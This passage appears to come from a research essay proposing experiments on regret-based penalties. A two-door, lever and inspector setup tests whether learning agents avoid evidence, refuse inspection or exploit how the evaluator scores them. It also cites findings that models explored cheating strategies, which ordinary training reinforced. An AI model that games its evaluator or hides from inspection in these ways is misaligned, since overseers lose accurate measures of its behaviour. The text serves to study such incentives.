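| Ex-ante regret at every step | −4 | 8 | 7 |
| Hindsight regret measured from the start | −10 | 2 | 1 |
| Hindsight regret in the room only | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, counting only opened boxes | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The same, using the causal model | 5 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The theory of reward shaping predicts that an ex-ante penalty at every step won't change which door the agent chooses and may help it learn faster. Sarver's model of menus predicts that the agent will take the narrow door when the penalty applies only in the room. The accounts of late evidence and vague models predict that it will pull the lever and take the wide door in the last two conditions.

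Measuring regret from the start should correct the choice of door, but only if the calculation includes what was in the wide room. If it includes only opened boxes, and nobody opens the wide room's boxes after the agent takes the narrow door, the narrow door scores 5 again.

The predictions also include thresholds, which would help distinguish these explanations from a general dislike of the wide room. Without the lever, the agent should switch to the narrow door when the inspector opens the unchosen box more than half the time, or when the causal model's accuracy exceeds 75%, so a more accurate evaluator would lead the agent to a worse choice. If λ changes, the thresholds should move as the formulas predict.

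Another variation would test whether the agent's own discoveries count against it. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the set of comparison procedures in advance and judges each by its own history. A comparison procedure therefore can't use a skill merely because the agent developed it. In the earlier example of 100 visits to the two-box room, an agent with λ = 3 that has made more than 25 visits should refuse to have the boxes opened if the evaluator applies the discovery to past choices. If the evaluator doesn't, the agent should have them opened whenever it gets the chance.

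The same tests would need several kinds of learner. An agent with γ = 0 should never use the lever, and when the penalty applies only in the room, it should have no preference between the doors. An ex-ante penalty at every step should lead even this agent to the wide door, because choosing the narrow one immediately incurs the regret of 3. If short-sighted agents start to use the lever or favour the narrow door after researchers select the best-scoring runs, the selection has revealed the incentive, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

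An agent that never pulls the lever may not have discovered what the lever does. Farquhar and colleagues checked for this in their programming experiment and found that models explored the cheating strategies under both training methods, though only ordinary training reinforced them. In the two-door test, researchers should likewise confirm that the agent sometimes pulled the lever and then took the wide door during training. They could also force it to do both in some episodes and see whether it continues when free to choose.
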